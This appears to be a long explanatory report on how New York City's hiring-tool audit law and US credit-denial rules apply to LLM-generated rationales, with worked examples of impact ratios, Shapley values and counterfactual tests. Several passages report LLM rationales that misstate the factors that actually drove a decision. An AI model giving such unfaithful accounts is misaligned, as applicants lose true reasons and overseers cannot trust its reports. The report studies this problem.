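If a tool selects 80 of 200 applicants in one group and 50 of 200 in another, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.25, and the second group's impact ratio is 0.25/0.40 = 0.625. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

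Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio in the example is well below 0.8, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. DCWP states in its published answers that the law does not require any specific action in response to an audit's results, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

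If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of its members who scored above that median:

impact ratio = scoring rate of a group ÷ scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

This can give a very different result. Suppose the tool scores the same 400 applicants, and 110 people in the first group and 90 in the second score above the median. The scoring rates are 0.55 and 0.45, and their ratio is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the 80 people in the first group and 50 in the second who reach a higher cut-off, the ratio of interview rates is still 0.625, but the employer could correctly publish 0.82. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) objects that the required metrics often fail to represent how employers use these tools.

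They also show how much depends on applicants whose sex or race nobody recorded. If *x* applicants are missing this information, and a group has *n* known applicants of whom *s* were successful, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

With 50 such applicants in the example, the second group's rate could be anywhere from 50/250 to 100/250. If the first group's rate stays at 0.40, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1. These limits assume that every missing applicant belongs to one group, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely. On that assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28 per cent.

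### Why false rationales leave the audit unchanged

The auditor needs each applicant's group and result, and neither formula uses the model's rationales. If someone shuffled the rationales among the files of the 270 rejected applicants in the example, the impact ratio would still be 0.625.

Rationales can affect the impact ratio indirectly. If recruiters read them before choosing whom to interview, a persuasive rationale may change their choices, and the audit will reflect that change. A false rationale would have the same effect as an equally persuasive true one.

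Because an audit does not rely on the rationales, it can reveal a large gap of the kind Karvonen and Marks found even if no rationale mentions it. But it is less likely to draw attention to the smaller effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring. For example, if a tool selects 40 per cent of one group and 36 per cent of another, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.90.

The ratio also doesn't show what caused a disparity, since the groups may differ in their qualifications. Identifying the cause takes a counterfactual test. An audit could also miss a penalty for age, disability or a two-year employment gap, because the law requires audits to cover only sex, race and ethnicity.

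### Rationales and the accuracy of the notice

Local Law 144 requires the notice to name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool "will use in the assessment", so a false rationale can make the notice inaccurate. This would happen if the logistics firm's notice listed supervisory experience, skills and certificates while the model took nine points off for an employment gap.

An employer can easily make this mistake by drafting the notice from the job description or a sample of rationales. Neither would likely have revealed the preference for Spanish speakers that Arcuschin and colleagues found in one model.

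The word "use" makes it hard for the employer to argue that the notice only has to cover what it told the tool to assess, because a model that marks people down for an employment gap is using the gap even if nobody told it to. A better defence is that the notice said "work history", which includes gaps. Neither the law nor the rule specifies how detailed the list must be, and a general notice on a careers page is acceptable. Vague wording is therefore safer for the employer but less useful to the applicant. Failure to provide a notice is a separate violation, but the law does not specify whether an inaccurate notice counts as a failure.

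Even so, the rationales are worth checking against the notice. If hundreds of them cite frequent job changes and the notice mentions only skills and certificates, either the notice is incomplete or the rationales are false, and both are problems for the employer. This check takes little effort, but it finds only the factors that appear in the rationales, so counterfactual tests are needed to find any others.

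Replacing the model can also make an accurate notice outdated, because models can weigh the same qualification differently. If the new model uses a characteristic that the notice does not name, the employer should correct the notice at least ten business days before switching.

### Few audits and little enforcement

*Null Compliance* provides the early evidence on compliance. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched for the required documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, they found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the search could not find notices that employers email after someone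 applies.

The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting those numbers. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't influence decisions enough to be covered. The researchers therefore could not calculate a rate of non-compliance. Of 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

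Employers also have a reason not to publish. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more. A published ratio of 0.625 could be evidence in such a case. Only nine of the 386 ratios the researchers collected were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers kept bad results private, though this doesn't prove that they did.

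By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator, which provide no evidence about a real tool. The researchers could not find the date of first use, which the law requires, for 86 per cent of the audits. When they published in June 2025, they knew of no enforcement action by DCWP.

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective in a December 2025 report. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75 per cent of the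 calls about automated employment decision tools never reached DCWP.

The review that found 17 potential violations could not detect employers that used a covered tool and posted nothing. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the review took its 32 company names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had collected published audits. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

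DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and to make more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found. That leaves applicants to detect many violations, though they usually cannot see whether an employer uses a covered tool.

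WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city has since given DCWP a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that DCWP's commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities, alongside pricing and subscriptions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the administration's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

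In August 2026, DCWP's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still directed employers to the 2021 law, the 2023 rule and the answers published in June 2023. An employer that uses an LLM only to summarise résumés has to decide from those documents whether it needs an audit.

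## Credit denials under American federal law

American lenders must tell applicants why they were denied credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, gives applicants this right, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B and publishes an official interpretation of it. Because a credit notice must explain the individual applicant's result, which Local Law 144 does not require of employers, a lender that copies a false rationale into the notice can break the law.

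### What the lender must tell the applicant

The duty applies when a lender takes *adverse action*, which includes refusing an application and, in many cases, cutting a customer's existing credit. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the part of its interpretation that covers notices, treats an application as complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers. The lender has 30 days from then to notify the applicant of its decision. It can give its reasons in that notice or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. An applicant has 60 days to ask, after which the lender must answer within 30 days of the request. The rules are looser for larger businesses.

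A lender may give its reasons as late as about 120 days after receiving a complete application. By then it may have replaced the model or rewritten the prompt, and a rationale from the new version would come from a system that had no part in the decision. Regulation B allows a lender to write its reasons after the decision, but they must still be accurate.

The reasons must also be specific, and they must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but according to the interpretation, more than four are unlikely to help. An LLM-generated list of eight weaknesses in a file would obscure the principal reasons for the denial.

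A lender can give a reason as short as "length of residence", without explaining that the residence was too short or why that counted against the applicant. But the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

This standard is close to faithfulness, except that a credit notice has to give only the principal reasons. A rationale can therefore comply if it omits a factor worth one point out of 100, but not if it omits the factor that decided the case.

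The duty to give notice can arise before anyone fills in a formal application. If a lender's chatbot asks someone about income and debts and then says the lender would not approve a mortgage, the lender has probably denied an application and owes a notice. The interpretation gives a similar example of a lender telling an enquirer that it would refuse a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy.

Some people apply through an intermediary that passes their details to several lenders and sends one combined notice. If the notice gives reasons, it must show which lender each reason came from. A lender is not liable for the intermediary's mistakes if it supplied accurate information on time and maintained reasonable procedures to prevent violations. This would protect a lender if the intermediary's LLM garbled its accurate reasons, but not if the lender itself passed on a false rationale.

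### A correct denial with a false reason

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 43 per cent of income. One applicant's payments come to 52 per cent, so the lender's software denies the loan automatically. An LLM then drafts the denial letter and gives as the reason that she has been in her current job for only eight months. Although the denial was sound and the eight-month figure is correct, the letter violates Regulation B because length of employment played no part in the decision. When a single factor triggers an automatic denial, the CFPB requires the lender to disclose that specific factor.

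An applicant has a right to accurate reasons even if the lender was right to deny the loan. A true reason can help her qualify later. The applicant in the example could pay down her debts, but after reading the letter she might wait until she had been in the job longer. A true reason also helps to expose mistakes. If the lender had counted one of her debts twice, a letter about employment would give her no reason to check the debt figures.

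LLM-generated rationales can easily cite missing paperwork, since most files lack something. The interpretation allows a lender to deny an application as incomplete if the lender doesn't have enough information to decide. A lender that had enough information and decided on other grounds cannot give missing information as the reason. "No proof of bonus income" would therefore be a defective reason for a denial based on debt.

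A lender also can't replace the true reason with a false one that sounds more sensible. Under the interpretation, for example, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" if it was an actual reason, even when the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Arcuschin and colleagues found models that approved formally written applications more often. If informal writing was a principal reason for a denial, the lender has to say so in the notice.

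A creditor that denies credit for an unlawful reason, such as the applicant's religion, cannot fix the problem by changing the wording of the notice, because an accurate notice would reveal the discrimination and a false one would be a second violation.

### Scoring, judgment and combinations

Under the interpretation, the reasons a lender gives must reflect how it made its decision. If the lender used a credit scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors the system scored, and they must include every factor that was a principal reason for the denial.

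In a judgmental system, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record that "the person making the decision" reviewed. A loan officer who never opened the bank statements cannot cite overdrafts that appear in them. A lender that gives an LLM the whole file and asks it to draft the letter may therefore break this rule, because the LLM may cite something true that the officer never saw.

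Many lenders combine the two. Suppose a lender rejects applicants who score below 620 on its scorecard, passes those who score 660 or more to a loan officer for a final check, and asks the officer to decide the cases in between on the score and the file together. The source of the reasons depends on where the application failed:

| Scorecard result | What happens next | Where the reasons must come from |
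|---|---|---|
| 605 | The lender denies the application on the score | Factors scored by the scorecard |
| 690 | The officer denies the application after the final check | Factors the officer reviewed |
| 640 | The officer weighs the file and denies the application | Both |

An applicant who scored 690 may have lost points on the scorecard for a short credit history. The short history cannot be the reason for the denial unless the officer also counted it against her. The same applies if the judgmental stage comes first.

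### Which kind of system is a language model?

Regulation B defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically", based on key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction, and determines, alone or with other information, whether the applicant is creditworthy. An LLM that scores every file against a cut-off fits this definition fairly well, because no person weighs the file and the score determines the result.

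A lender could object that an LLM reads a whole file, including its prose, rather than a set of key attributes. It could also object that "mechanically" implies a fixed formula, whereas an LLM may score the same file differently on different runs. The second objection is weaker, since random variation in a computer's output is not human judgment.

But Regulation B also defines a judgmental system as any system that is not "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". To meet this higher standard, the developer must build the system to evaluate creditworthiness, use data that compares creditworthy applicants with others, and validate it statistically both at the start and periodically afterwards. A general-purpose LLM with a prompt will rarely meet the standard, so the same LLM can be a credit scoring system under one definition and a judgmental system under the other. The drafters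 were thinking of scorecards and loan officers, and neither the definitions nor the interpretation settles which category applies to LLMs, so a careful lender would check what each one requires.

If the LLM is a credit scoring system, the reasons given for a denial must come from the factors it scored. A conventional scorecard lists those factors. The criteria in a prompt show only what the lender asked the model to score. The model also receives the rest of the applicant's file, which may affect the score.

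Asking the model for a separate mark on each criterion helps only partly. If ordinary software adds up the marks, the lender knows which marks lowered the total but not why the model gave them. The model might take four points off "financial stability" because the applicant's covering letter was informal, and a notice that cited financial stability would then inaccurately describe the factor that lowered the score.

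If the LLM is a judgmental system and no person takes part in the decision, the interpretation's wording does not apply to anyone. The lender would still have to find out which parts of the file affected the decision, because the general requirement to describe the factors actually considered also covers judgmental systems. It would not be enough to treat the model as the decision-maker and accept any reason drawn from the file because the model "reviewed" all of it.

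The position changes if a loan officer makes the decision after reading the model's output. If she studies the file and reaches her own conclusion, the notice should give her reasons. The case is harder if she reads the model's rationale but not the file. If the rationale cites debts of 52 per cent of income and she denies the loan because she considers that too high, debt is her real reason, even if the model's low score came from something else. But if she would have approved the loan with the same debts and a better score, the score contributed to the denial, and the lender also needs to know what produced it. This resembles an in-between score in a combined system, where the reasons must come from both parts. A lender has to measure how much its reviewers rely on the model's recommendation.

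Suppose instead that a lender uses an LLM only to copy figures from payslips into a conventional scorecard. The reasons for a denial then come from the scorecard, not from anything the LLM says about the applicant. A copying error would still harm the applicant, but a notice citing income would at least direct her to the figure to check.

### Disclosures about credit reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which regulates the companies that compile reports on consumers, also requires lenders to make disclosures. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that if a credit report contributed to a denial, the lender must name the company that supplied the report. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them.

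These disclosures do not satisfy Regulation B. The key factors explain the credit score, but the lender may have denied the loan for another reason. Suppose an applicant has a score of 690, with high card balances and a short credit history as the key factors. The lender accepts scores above 660 but refuses the loan because it can't verify her income. The key factors accurately explain her score but had nothing to do with the denial. An LLM with the credit report in its prompt could easily repeat them as the reasons for the denial, because they are already worded like reasons.

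Telling the applicant that the lender used a credit report isn't enough either. If the lender denied the loan because the report showed missed payments, the CFPB requires the notice to give the missed payments as the reason.

The FCRA duties depend on where the information came from. A lender that buys a rent history from a reporting company has to name the company, but this duty doesn't apply to bank statements the applicant uploads herself. Regulation B requires the notice to include late rent if it was a principal reason for the denial, whatever the source of the information. The FCRA also requires disclosure when a denial relied on information from other outside sources. A lender that lets an LLM search the web while assessing applicants therefore needs to know what the search returned and whether it affected the decision.

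### Why the nearest sample reason fails

Regulation B provides sample notices with a checklist of common reasons, such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A lender can easily have software match each LLM rationale to the closest entry.

Suppose a model marks an applicant down because she is a freelance musician. The software picks "income insufficient" because musicians often earn little, although she earns enough for the loan. The instructions that accompany the forms do not allow this. If the closest listed reason is not the factor the lender used, the lender must add the real reason or tick "other" and explain. In the instructions' example, a lender that counts only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would describe a different test.

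The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it told lenders that they could not excuse a breach by saying their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) covers the use of the sample forms. According to *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023), a summary by the trade group Independent Community Bankers of America, lenders cannot simply use forms that do not reflect the actual reason.

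Lawyers who advise the industry objected. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) accused the agency of "overt suspicion" towards AI and described the second circular as an expansion of the first. The industry argues from the text that the circulars demanded more detail than the CFPB's own forms, and that if "length of employment" is enough when a loan officer denies an application, it should also be enough when a lender uses AI.

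The argument is right about detail, since the interpretation expressly states that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it makes no exception for AI. But even a short reason must be true. "Length of employment" is an adequate reason when length of employment decided the case, whether a person or an AI made the decision. The requirement to give the actual factor comes from the interpretation and the forms' instructions, not from the circulars.

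How broadly a lender can name a factor is still debatable. If a model reacts to frequent overdrafts, "bank account history" is true but gives the applicant very little information. The examples of bank references and the age of a car support the narrower description, because each names the factor in the terms the lender used.

### The law since the circulars

The CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Lenders and applicants can no longer cite them as the agency's current position. Regulation B and its official interpretation remain in force. Neither contains an exception for technology that a lender doesn't understand, so withdrawing the first circular did not give lenders a defence based on a model's opacity.

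The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, but the core changes do not concern notices of denial. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes three such changes in a rule published in April 2026 and effective from 21 July. The rule removes liability for disparate impact, which means a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. In August 2026, the CFPB's website still carried the interpretation's requirements for accurate reasons.

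The rule does make those reasons more important. Suppose a model penalises informal English and so rejects more immigrants. Under the amended regulation, that would not violate ECOA unless the lender chose or used writing style as a proxy to disadvantage immigrants. But if writing style was a principal reason for a denial, the lender would still have to say so in its notice, and applicants might learn of the practice that way. Some state laws, including those of New York and Illinois, still allow disparate-impact claims.

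The amendment may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges it in court, and Greenberg Traurig notes that judges no longer have to defer to the CFPB's reading of ECOA. In principle, a judge could also disagree with the CFPB on the notice rules. But the Act itself requires a statement of reasons to contain the specific reasons for the action, so a judge would have little basis for accepting false ones. Applicants can sue under ECOA themselves, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the agency's priorities.

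### Guidance from bank supervisors

Bank supervisors check how banks manage their models, but their recent guidance adds little to the duty to give reasons. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued revised guidance with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The revised guidance excludes AI agents and generative AI, including LLMs, so it covers a bank's conventional scorecard but not an LLM doing the same job. The OCC announced that the agencies would ask for public comments on banks' use of generative AI and AI agents.

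The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners issued on 4 November, partly fills that gap. It covers lending decisions and applies to ordinary AI systems, because the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's position is that the technology does not change a bank's legal obligations, but its complexity and opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. The framework creates no enforceable standards. It lists things a bank "may" do, such as considering explainability when it decides how risky a use is.

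Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, considers the AI guidance for banks from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) inadequate. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's complaint that the framework does not address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group also wants the framework to state that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for AI risks. In a separate report, it called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models.

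The criticism of the framework is fair, because noting that outcomes may be hard to explain doesn't tell an examiner what to do about it. But the guaranteed explanation would largely repeat Regulation B's requirements. In August, before the OCC published the framework, Better Markets (2026) itself argued that ECOA already requires specific and accurate reasons and that regulators should enforce it. Independent audits would add more, because an applicant who receives a plausible letter can't tell whether its reasons are false.

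Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS. Even an accurate notice would not solve this problem, because "rental history" might be the true reason for a denial and still stand in for race or national origin. A lender therefore has to check the factor itself as well as the accuracy of the notice.

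### When a model's rationale meets the duty

A model's rationale does not by itself meet the lender's duty to state reasons, because the text cannot show which factors decided the case. A lender can use it as the statement of reasons only if separate evidence shows that the factors it lists were principal reasons for this applicant's denial and that it omits no principal reason. Those factors must also come from the stage the applicant failed.

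Suppose a rationale blames high debts and a short time in the job. The lender runs the applicant's file 50 times as it stands and 50 times with each of three changes:

| Version of the file | Approvals out of 50 |
|---|---:|
| Unchanged | 4 |
| Lower debts | 41 |
| Longer time in the job | 5 |
| More formal covering letter | 19 |

Debt belongs in the notice, but time in the job does not, because one extra approval is well within chance. The covering letter made a substantial difference, and the rationale omitted it. Whether the letter counts as a principal reason depends on how the lender ranks the factors, and Regulation B allows some choice of method. A lender that sent the rationale unchanged would certainly be giving one false reason, time in the job, and might be withholding a true one, the covering letter.

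Testing one denial this way takes 200 model runs and covers only the factors that someone thought of. A study of other applicants could not replace the test, because it could not show which factor decided this case.

Regulation B excuses errors in notices only if they are mechanical, electronic or clerical, unintentional, and made despite procedures reasonably designed to avoid them. A lender that copied untested model rationales into its letters would have trouble excusing a false reason this way. Such copying is hard to describe as a reasonable procedure for avoiding errors, particularly now that published research shows how often model rationales omit decisive factors.

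Using an LLM is less risky if it only phrases the reasons that a scorecard or fixed rule already supplied. The lender can then compare each letter with the recorded factors and correct any that the LLM added, dropped or changed.

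## Choosing the principal reasons

A lender that knows which factors counted against an applicant must still decide which were the principal reasons for the denial. The CFPB's interpretation of Regulation B describes two acceptable methods for credit scoring systems and allows any other method that produces substantially similar results. The two described methods start from the points the applicant received for each factor, but an LLM does not assign such points.

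### Two methods on one scorecard

Suppose a scorecard has four factors and a pass mark of 200. An applicant scores 140, and the lender denies the loan. Under the first method, the lender compares her points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, then picks the factors where she fell furthest short. The second method uses the average for all applicants instead.

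| Factor | Applicant | Average just above pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Length of employment | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Debt | 30 | 70 | 40 | 45 | 15 |
| Credit history | 50 | 55 | 5 | 70 | 20 |
| Length of residence | 40 | 35 | −5 | 30 | −10 |
| Total | 140 | 205 | 65 | 195 | 55 |

The first method gives debt and length of employment as the principal reasons. The second puts length of employment first, credit history second and debt third. A lender that names two reasons could therefore lawfully send either of two different notices about the same application. If it names three, both notices give the same reasons in a different order.

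In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) observe that neither method accounts for what it would have taken to get the loan. The applicant needed 60 more points. Improving her debt to the near-pass average would have added 40, leaving her at 180, so addressing the leading reason under the first method would not have been enough by itself. They also note that it is unclear whether lenders use either method.

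### Ranking factors without points

An LLM that reads the same application returns a score of 140, or just a denial. The answer doesn't come from a table of points, so the lender has to work out each factor's contribution by editing the application and running the model again.

The simplest way is to change one factor at a time. The lender replaces the applicant's debts with those of a typical applicant just above the pass mark, keeps everything else the same and records how far the score rises. On the scorecard it rises by 40 points, the same as the debt shortfall in the table, because the points for one factor don't depend on the others. An LLM reads the whole file together, so the effect of high debts may depend on the applicant's income, job or past defaults.

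Changing one fact at a time can miss every reason for a denial. Suppose a model denies anyone with a recent bankruptcy and anyone whose debt payments exceed 43 per cent of income, and an applicant has both problems. If the lender removes only the bankruptcy or lowers only the debt payments, the model still denies the loan. Each fact therefore has a measured effect of zero, although together they fully explain the denial.

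### Shapley values

*Shapley values* avoid this failure by testing each factor in combination with the others. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's output among its players. SHAP values, which lenders already use to explain conventional models, apply the same idea.

The lender starts with a comparison file that the model approves, then replaces its facts with the applicant's, one at a time, until the two files match. How much each replacement lowers the result may depend on which facts the lender has already replaced. A factor's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order of replacement.

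Let *v*(*S*) be how far the result falls below that of the comparison file when the factors in the set *S* have the applicant's values and the rest keep the comparison values. With *n* factors, the Shapley value of factor *j* is

φ(*j*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other factors, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of factors in it. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly those factors come before *j*. The second bracket is what *j* adds at that point.

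In the bankruptcy example, *v* is 1 for a denial and 0 for an approval. The bankruptcy and the debts are each enough to cause a denial, so whichever is added first raises *v* from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each fact one half.

Shapley values always add up to the whole gap between the two files. For the four-factor scorecard they are 25, 40, 5 and −5, the same as the shortfalls from the first method. That makes them a natural extension of the method to models without points, though the CFPB's interpretation does not mention them. Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed this version for credit denials in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). They point out that it only requires running the model on altered inputs, which a lender can also do with an LLM.

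Take the LLM that approved an unchanged file in 4 of 50 runs, the same file with lower debts in 41, and the file with a more formal covering letter in 19. Suppose that it approves the file with both changes in 46. That last version serves as the comparison file:

- Debt costs 46 − 19 = 27 approvals if it goes in first and 41 − 4 = 37 if it goes in second, for an average of 32.
- The letter costs 46 − 41 = 5 approvals if it goes in first and 19 − 4 = 15 if it goes in second, for an average of 10.

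The two values add up to 42, the full difference between 46 and 4. With 50 runs of each version, random variation could move either value by about 5. Debt clearly ranks first, and the letter probably contributed too.

### Problems with Shapley-based reasons

A Shapley value of one half can describe opposite situations. Suppose another model denies a loan only if the applicant has both high debts and a short time in the job. Each fact again gets one half, but changing either one is enough for approval, whereas the applicant with the bankruptcy needs to fix two problems. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) give a similar pair of examples about evidence of default. A lender can tell the cases apart by keeping the model's result for each combination of facts as well as the averages.

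The values also depend on the comparison file. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit applications and compared each declined applicant with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed. Switching from 50 drawn at random from that group to the 50 whose files the model treated as most similar changed the leading reason for 32 per cent of declined applicants. Replacing the model with the true risk formula, with the same comparison applicants, changed it for only about 7 per cent.

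One simulated applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53 per cent of her credit limit. The random group also used 53 per cent on average, so her borrowing looked normal and the overdue account was the leading reason. Everyone in the similar group had been late with a payment, but they used only 27 per cent of their limits on average, so heavy borrowing became the leading reason. The researchers picked this case because the change was unusually large. The interpretation's first method refers to applicants at or slightly above the pass mark and does not require them to resemble the person denied, so the random group is closer to its wording.

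Calculating the values with an LLM can take many runs, because *n* factors produce 2*ⁿ* versions of the file. Four factors need 16 versions, and ten need 1,024, or 51,200 runs at 50 runs per version. Software can estimate the values from a sample of versions, which takes fewer runs but adds error. Some versions will also describe people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with a 25-year credit history, and the model's response to such a file is weak evidence of how it treats a real applicant.

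The exact total can also give false reassurance. If the lender leaves the covering letter off its list of factors, the applicant's own letter stays in every version. The values for the listed factors still add up exactly, but they don't show the letter's influence.

### Tests on credit models

Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, then both at Stanford, tested tools of this kind with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), they trained conventional credit models on real credit-bureau data and selected 3,000 applicants whom a model would reject. Several companies' tools and some open-source ones then listed four factors behind each rejection.

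The researchers had no list of true reasons to compare with the answers, so they used two indirect tests. The first finds another applicant who closely matches the rejected one on the four named factors. If those factors explain the rejection, the model should usually reject the look-alike too. The second improves the four factors and checks whether the model now accepts the applicant. These were the average results for complex models, some with hundreds of inputs:

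| How the tool chose four factors | Look-alikes accepted | Applicants accepted after improving the four factors |
|---|---:|---:|
| SHAP, largest contributions towards rejection | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one applicant. It did much better on simple models, but on complex ones its four factors were barely more informative than four chosen at random. Two SHAP tools ranked factors by the size of their effect and ignored its direction. This kind of ranking can list a factor that helped the applicant as a reason for rejecting her. The models accepted 15 to 24 per cent of the look-alikes for these tools.

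The best tools therefore identified factors that separated rejected applicants from accepted ones. But improving all four named factors still left about 87 per cent of applicants rejected. Many were far above the risk cut-off, and each input has little effect in a model with hundreds of them. The test also changed only those factors, whereas an applicant who pays down one card usually improves several related figures.

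Even the better SHAP tools agreed on an average of only 1.8 of the four factors for the complex models. Much of the disagreement disappeared when the researchers grouped related inputs, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. A notice that gave late mortgage payments as the reason would cover all three. Blattner and Spiess could not test translating inputs into ordinary reasons this way because the data provider had hidden many of the inputs' names. None of the models was an LLM, so the figures support using SHAP on a lender's scorecard or statistical model more than on an LLM's prompt.

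### Reasons and advice

Barocas and colleagues distinguish principal reasons, which are what the lender held against the applicant, from *counterfactual explanations*, which offer her recourse by describing a change she could make to get a different decision. "Income insufficient" is a principal reason, while "You would have been approved with $5,000 more income" is a counterfactual explanation.

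The explanation that best helps an applicant get a different decision can be a poor account of why she was refused, and vice versa. A search for recourse favours facts that are easy to change, so it could direct her to her savings when the decision was based mainly on her race. She would then not know that she had grounds for a complaint. Principal reasons can reveal a factor she cannot change, but they may not help her get a loan.

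Good advice also requires knowledge that a lender lacks. Barocas and colleagues give the example of someone who follows advice to earn more by changing jobs. This resets their length of employment, which the model also counts, so the new application fails. Which change counts as "smallest" also depends on how the lender compares unlike things, such as a year in a job and $5,000 of income. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) recommends offering several alternatives in many situations, which at least lets applicants choose a change that suits them, though the advice may no longer hold if the lender retrains its model before they reapply.

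### Explanations that leave the person denied

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* measures how often LLM explanations of denials are *recourse-valid*, meaning that changing some or all of the facts they cite, without changing what the person is asking for, could reverse the decision. For example, if a student is denied a particular grant, the changes can't include applying for a different one.

If several independent grounds each justify the denial, the explanation has to cite at least one changeable fact from every ground. In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home. Either fact bars them under federal rules. The model Gemma-4-12B produced an accurate explanation that cited the excess assets and the right regulation but omitted the home. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the agency would deny the application again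 because of the home.

The study converted seven sets of rules into programs that could check every combination of facts. Three cover American food assistance, student aid and public housing, and four control access to computer systems. In six of the seven, at least 95 per cent of the denials with several independent grounds had no single correct reason that offered recourse. The exception was a set of permissions for a code-sharing site, where the grounds shared a fact, so changing it resolved them all.

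Twenty LLMs wrote 141,750 explanations of these programs' decisions. In the standard test, each model saw the rules, the request and the denial, and wrote two to four sentences for an audit log. Another LLM listed the facts each explanation cited, and the program calculated whether changing them could reverse the decision. This method matched a human reader's verdict on 95 per cent of a sample of 200 explanations.

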